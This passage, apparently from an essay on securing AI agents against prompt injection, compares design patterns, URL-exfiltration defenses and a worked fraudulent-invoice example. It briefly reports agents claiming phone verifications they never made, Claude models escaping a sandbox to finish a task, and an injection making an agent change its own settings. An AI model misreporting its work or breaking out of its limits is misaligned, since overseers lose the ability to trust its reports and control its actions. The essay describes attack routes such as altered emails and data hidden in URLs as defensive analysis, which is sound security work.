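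The office assistant has all three properties. It has to read outside email because invoices arrive that way, and it needs access to the company's money to pay them. The company therefore has to restrict the third property, by limiting payments to known accounts or having a person approve them. The rule shows where the assistant needs a check, but the company still has to make that check reliable. Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly. It hopes that oversight models can eventually approve actions instead, but the protection would then depend on a model again.

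In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each of their six design patterns gives up some flexibility. CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern.

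| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make its own document's answer wrong |
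| Dual model | One model has the tools, and another reads the text and stores its answers in variables | Corrupt the stored answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and isolated models | Corrupt the data the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

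One of their examples shows how a pattern can turn an attack into something human-style checks can address. An agent has to find the files that contain this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. With an ordinary agent, instructions in one malicious file could make it collect other files and send them to an attacker. In the map-reduce version, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake one. The software has reduced the prompt injection to a false document, which accountants already use purchase orders and callbacks to guard against.

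Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would barely limit an email and calendar assistant, because its choice of actions rarely depends on what an email says. But a hostile email could still alter the recipients or wording of a planned message. In their example, the altered message asks the user's coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. Meta's option of sending only to trusted recipients would keep secrets from leaving but would not stop this attack, because the coworker is a trusted recipient. The coworker is also likely to believe a message from a colleague's account.

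### Asking only about unfamiliar addresses

OpenAI's Safe Url applies a software rule and asks the user only when the rule is inconclusive. OpenAI says most attacks on ChatGPT try to get the assistant to send private information from a conversation to someone else, and that the model refuses in most of the cases OpenAI knows of. Safe Url is for the cases in which an attack persuades the model.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an agent sends the full web address to a site when it opens a link, and that an attacker can get a model to put private data into that address. A list of trusted sites would not be enough to prevent this, because some trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

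OpenAI instead checks whether the exact web address was already public. A separate program, with no access to users' conversations, explores the web and records the addresses it finds. If the address is on record, the agent can open it automatically, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. If the address is not on record, the system directs the agent to try another way or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

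This check works the same way however persuasive the attacker's message is, because the message isn't one of its inputs. The user also has to answer a narrower question than whether the agent's whole plan is safe. The check doesn't establish that a page is truthful, and OpenAI says a site could still try to deceive the user.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger, who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, calls the defense a significant improvement but not a complete fix. Small amounts of information can still leak, and the defense does nothing about prompt injection itself. He also worries that some developers at OpenAI may not know about it or use it. An earlier version was missing from the company's Mac and iPhone apps, so their users were exposed to a leak OpenAI had already addressed elsewhere.

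### Who may grant an exception

Every limit will sometimes block legitimate work, so designers have to decide who can lift it. In Claude Code, an attacker may get the sandbox's restrictions lifted by persuading the process that can lift them, or by wearing down the user who answers the process's requests. Cowork's original virtual machine had no component that an attacker could persuade to lift its restrictions.

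But Anthropic found it hard to keep everything inside that machine. Besides the agent's main loop, it later moved out the tool programs that users install on their own computers, partly because some of them have to work with other software there. Administrators decide which of these programs to allow, and users can also connect the agent to other services. Cowork therefore has exceptions, but people make them in its settings instead of in reply to an agent's request. An administrator who approves a tool in advance may choose badly, but isn't responding to an attacker's argument that the tool is needed immediately.

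Research on information-flow control distinguishes two kinds of exception: declassification, which permits the release of a particular piece of sensitive information, and endorsement, which lets the system treat some untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that outside content can never expand an agent's permissions by itself, so a policy has to authorize every exception, and the software has to keep enforcing the limits afterward. A digital signature might help justify an exception. For example, an agent could have more freedom to follow documentation signed by a software company than an anonymous web page. But the signature proves only who wrote the document, much as a callback proves only that a supplier sent an invoice.

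OpenAI's guide recommends that an agent pause when its task turns out to need more access, and that any new permission expire after a limited time. It also recommends telling operators which boundary stopped the agent and what evidence would justify an exception. This makes operators less tempted to turn off the protection or move the work to a less protected tool.

### A fraudulent invoice under two designs

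An example policy from Xiang and colleagues suits the office assistant. It lets the assistant start a money transfer only if the recipient is a verified contact. Suppose an impostor emails an invoice for $4,800 in the name of Northside Supplies. The impostor gives a new account number and says the finance department has already confirmed the change.

In the first design, the policy is in the model's instructions, and the payment tool accepts any account number. The model has to notice that a familiar supplier with an unfamiliar account is not a verified recipient. It then has to resist the claim about the finance department, make the call and wait for an answer. SEA's agents had similar instructions but checked only 14.5% of claims, and some reported calls they had never made. If the model fails at any of these steps, the tool may send the money.

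In the second design, the tool accepts only a supplier's name and an amount, and looks up the account in the company's contact list. The model can't enter an account number. It can only request a change to Northside's record, and that request freezes payments to Northside until an employee reaches the supplier at the number on file. The employee records the result in a system that the agent can't write to, and the payment tool reads it there. This design follows OpenAI's guide, which advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit and never relying only on advisory checks for effects that must not happen automatically.

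A simple formula shows what changes. Let *c* be the share of fraudulent account changes that someone checks, *d* the share of unchecked ones that the assistant pays, and *k* the share of checked ones that the callback wrongly confirms. Then

share of fraud paid = (1 − *c*) × *d* + *c* × *k*

Suppose the model checks 15% of the changes, pays half of those it doesn't check, and the callback fails 2% of the time. The 15% is close to SEA's average, and the other two numbers are invented. The company then pays 42.8% of the fraudulent requests. If the payment tool requires a check every time, *c* is 100% and the company pays 2%. In this second design *d* drops out, so the model's gullibility no longer affects this kind of fraud, and the remaining risk depends entirely on the callback.

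In the second design, the model can still compare the invoice with the purchase order, point out odd wording and prepare the details for the employee who makes the call. If it misjudges the email, the company loses a few minutes on the phone.

### When the contact list or the callback is compromised

In the second design, the company trusts its own records instead of the model. The table shows how both designs handle the Northside invoice and some variations of it.

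| Situation | The model decides whether to check | The payment tool requires the check |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor supplies a new account | Paid unless the model is suspicious | Held until a callback |
| The model claims to have called but has not | Paid | Held |
| Nobody answers the callback | Depends on the model | Held |
| An accomplice answers the callback | Probably paid | Paid |
| The attacker's account is already on the contact list | Probably paid | Paid |
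| A false invoice names the supplier's real account | Depends on the model | Paid unless another check stops it |

If the agent can edit the list, a deceptive email could lead it to add an attacker's account, much as an injection led Amp to change its own settings. A deceived employee could also add the account. The payment tool would then send every Northside payment to the attacker, and each payment would satisfy the policy. The real supplier's invoices would still show the old account number, so the harness should compare the number on each invoice with the list and report any difference, even though it never takes the payment account from the invoice.

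The callback depends on the records too. If Northside's phone number and bank account are in the same record, anyone who can edit that record can change the number first and then confirm the new account themselves when the company calls. The two checks would look independent, but the same access would defeat both. A company can reduce this risk by having different people control the two entries, and by continuing to call the old number for a while after someone changes it. Neither measure helps if the attacker has taken over the supplier's own phone line.

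Even with reliable records, the policy covers only who receives the money, so it has the same gap as the CaMeL rule in the example of Joe's bouquet. The payment tool could also require a matching purchase order and reject any payment larger than the order's total. That would stop many false invoices, but to catch one for goods that were ordered and never arrived, someone at the company has to know the goods are missing before the payment goes out.

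### Tasks that change along the way

The usual objection to strict designs is that useful agents have to change their plans. A programmer who asks an agent to fix failing tests can't say in advance which files the agent will need, because each repair changes what fails next. Xiang and colleagues argue that adding branches to the plan solves only part of the problem. Nobody can foresee every error, and an attacker who controls what a tool returns may be able to choose which branch the agent follows.

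Most of this drawback doesn't show up in AgentDojo, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a new plan. All 60 of the tasks that Li and colleagues built require one. They are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and give the agent more tools to choose from. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking. DRIFT plans in advance but lets a model approve departures from the plan.

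| Model | No defense | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 3.3% | 11.7% |

The losses are severe, but they would probably be smaller in a company than in the test. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping to ask. Strict systems rely on such questions to handle exceptions, so the results show how software limits perform when no person is available to answer. The models are also fairly old. Li and colleagues chose them because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attacks, and acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks are weak against the latest models.

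Real workloads fall between the two benchmarks, and nobody seems to have measured where. CaMeL completes roughly 80% of the AgentDojo tasks that don't need a new plan. If it completed none of the tasks that do, it would finish about 40% of the work at a company with an equal mix of both. An assistant that mainly files email and pays invoices might lose very little, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect, while a programming agent might become useless.

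Ma and colleagues found that attacks were most successful on the flexible tasks, and they think people usually leave an agent at least some details to fill in. A company that relaxes its rules for these tasks therefore gives up protection where attacks are most likely to succeed.

Xiang and colleagues want to let agents change their plans more safely. In one proposal, the agent lists every instruction it intends to follow, and the harness traces where each one came from. Depending on the task, the harness can reject instructions from outside sources, ask the user about them, or pass them to a model that receives only a structured record. In another proposal, a model writes a small program to check what a tool returns. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program accepts only a number from the right cell of the right table and ignores any other text on the page.

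These proposals would leave an attacker much less room to argue, but Xiang and colleagues offer them as research directions and report no tests. A structured record can also contain false information. In the billing example, the judge would see an old and a new address, and an attacker's address can be formatted just as well as the real service's. The judge would need independent evidence, such as signed documentation, just as an employee checking an invoice needs a phone number from another source.

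### More capable agents

Some critics argue that software limits will fail as agents get better at finding gaps in them, a concern strengthened by the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the limits in that incident were incomplete, which doesn't prove that limits can't work. It adds that people can read explicit rules and check the software that enforces them before anything goes wrong, which they can't do with a model's judgment.

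The reply is a sound defense of the principles, but a company has to rely on a particular system. The paper concedes that such systems are difficult to build, especially when they depend on large general-purpose services, as most useful agents do. A more capable agent can also get through a system with fewer gaps.

Better judgment in the model doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish an assigned task. It says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. OpenAI may be right that a very intelligent model would be harder to deceive than a person, but such a model could still work around a limit that blocked its goal. Controls that suit a customer-service worker may then be too weak for such a model, because few workers would search the refund software for a way past its cap.
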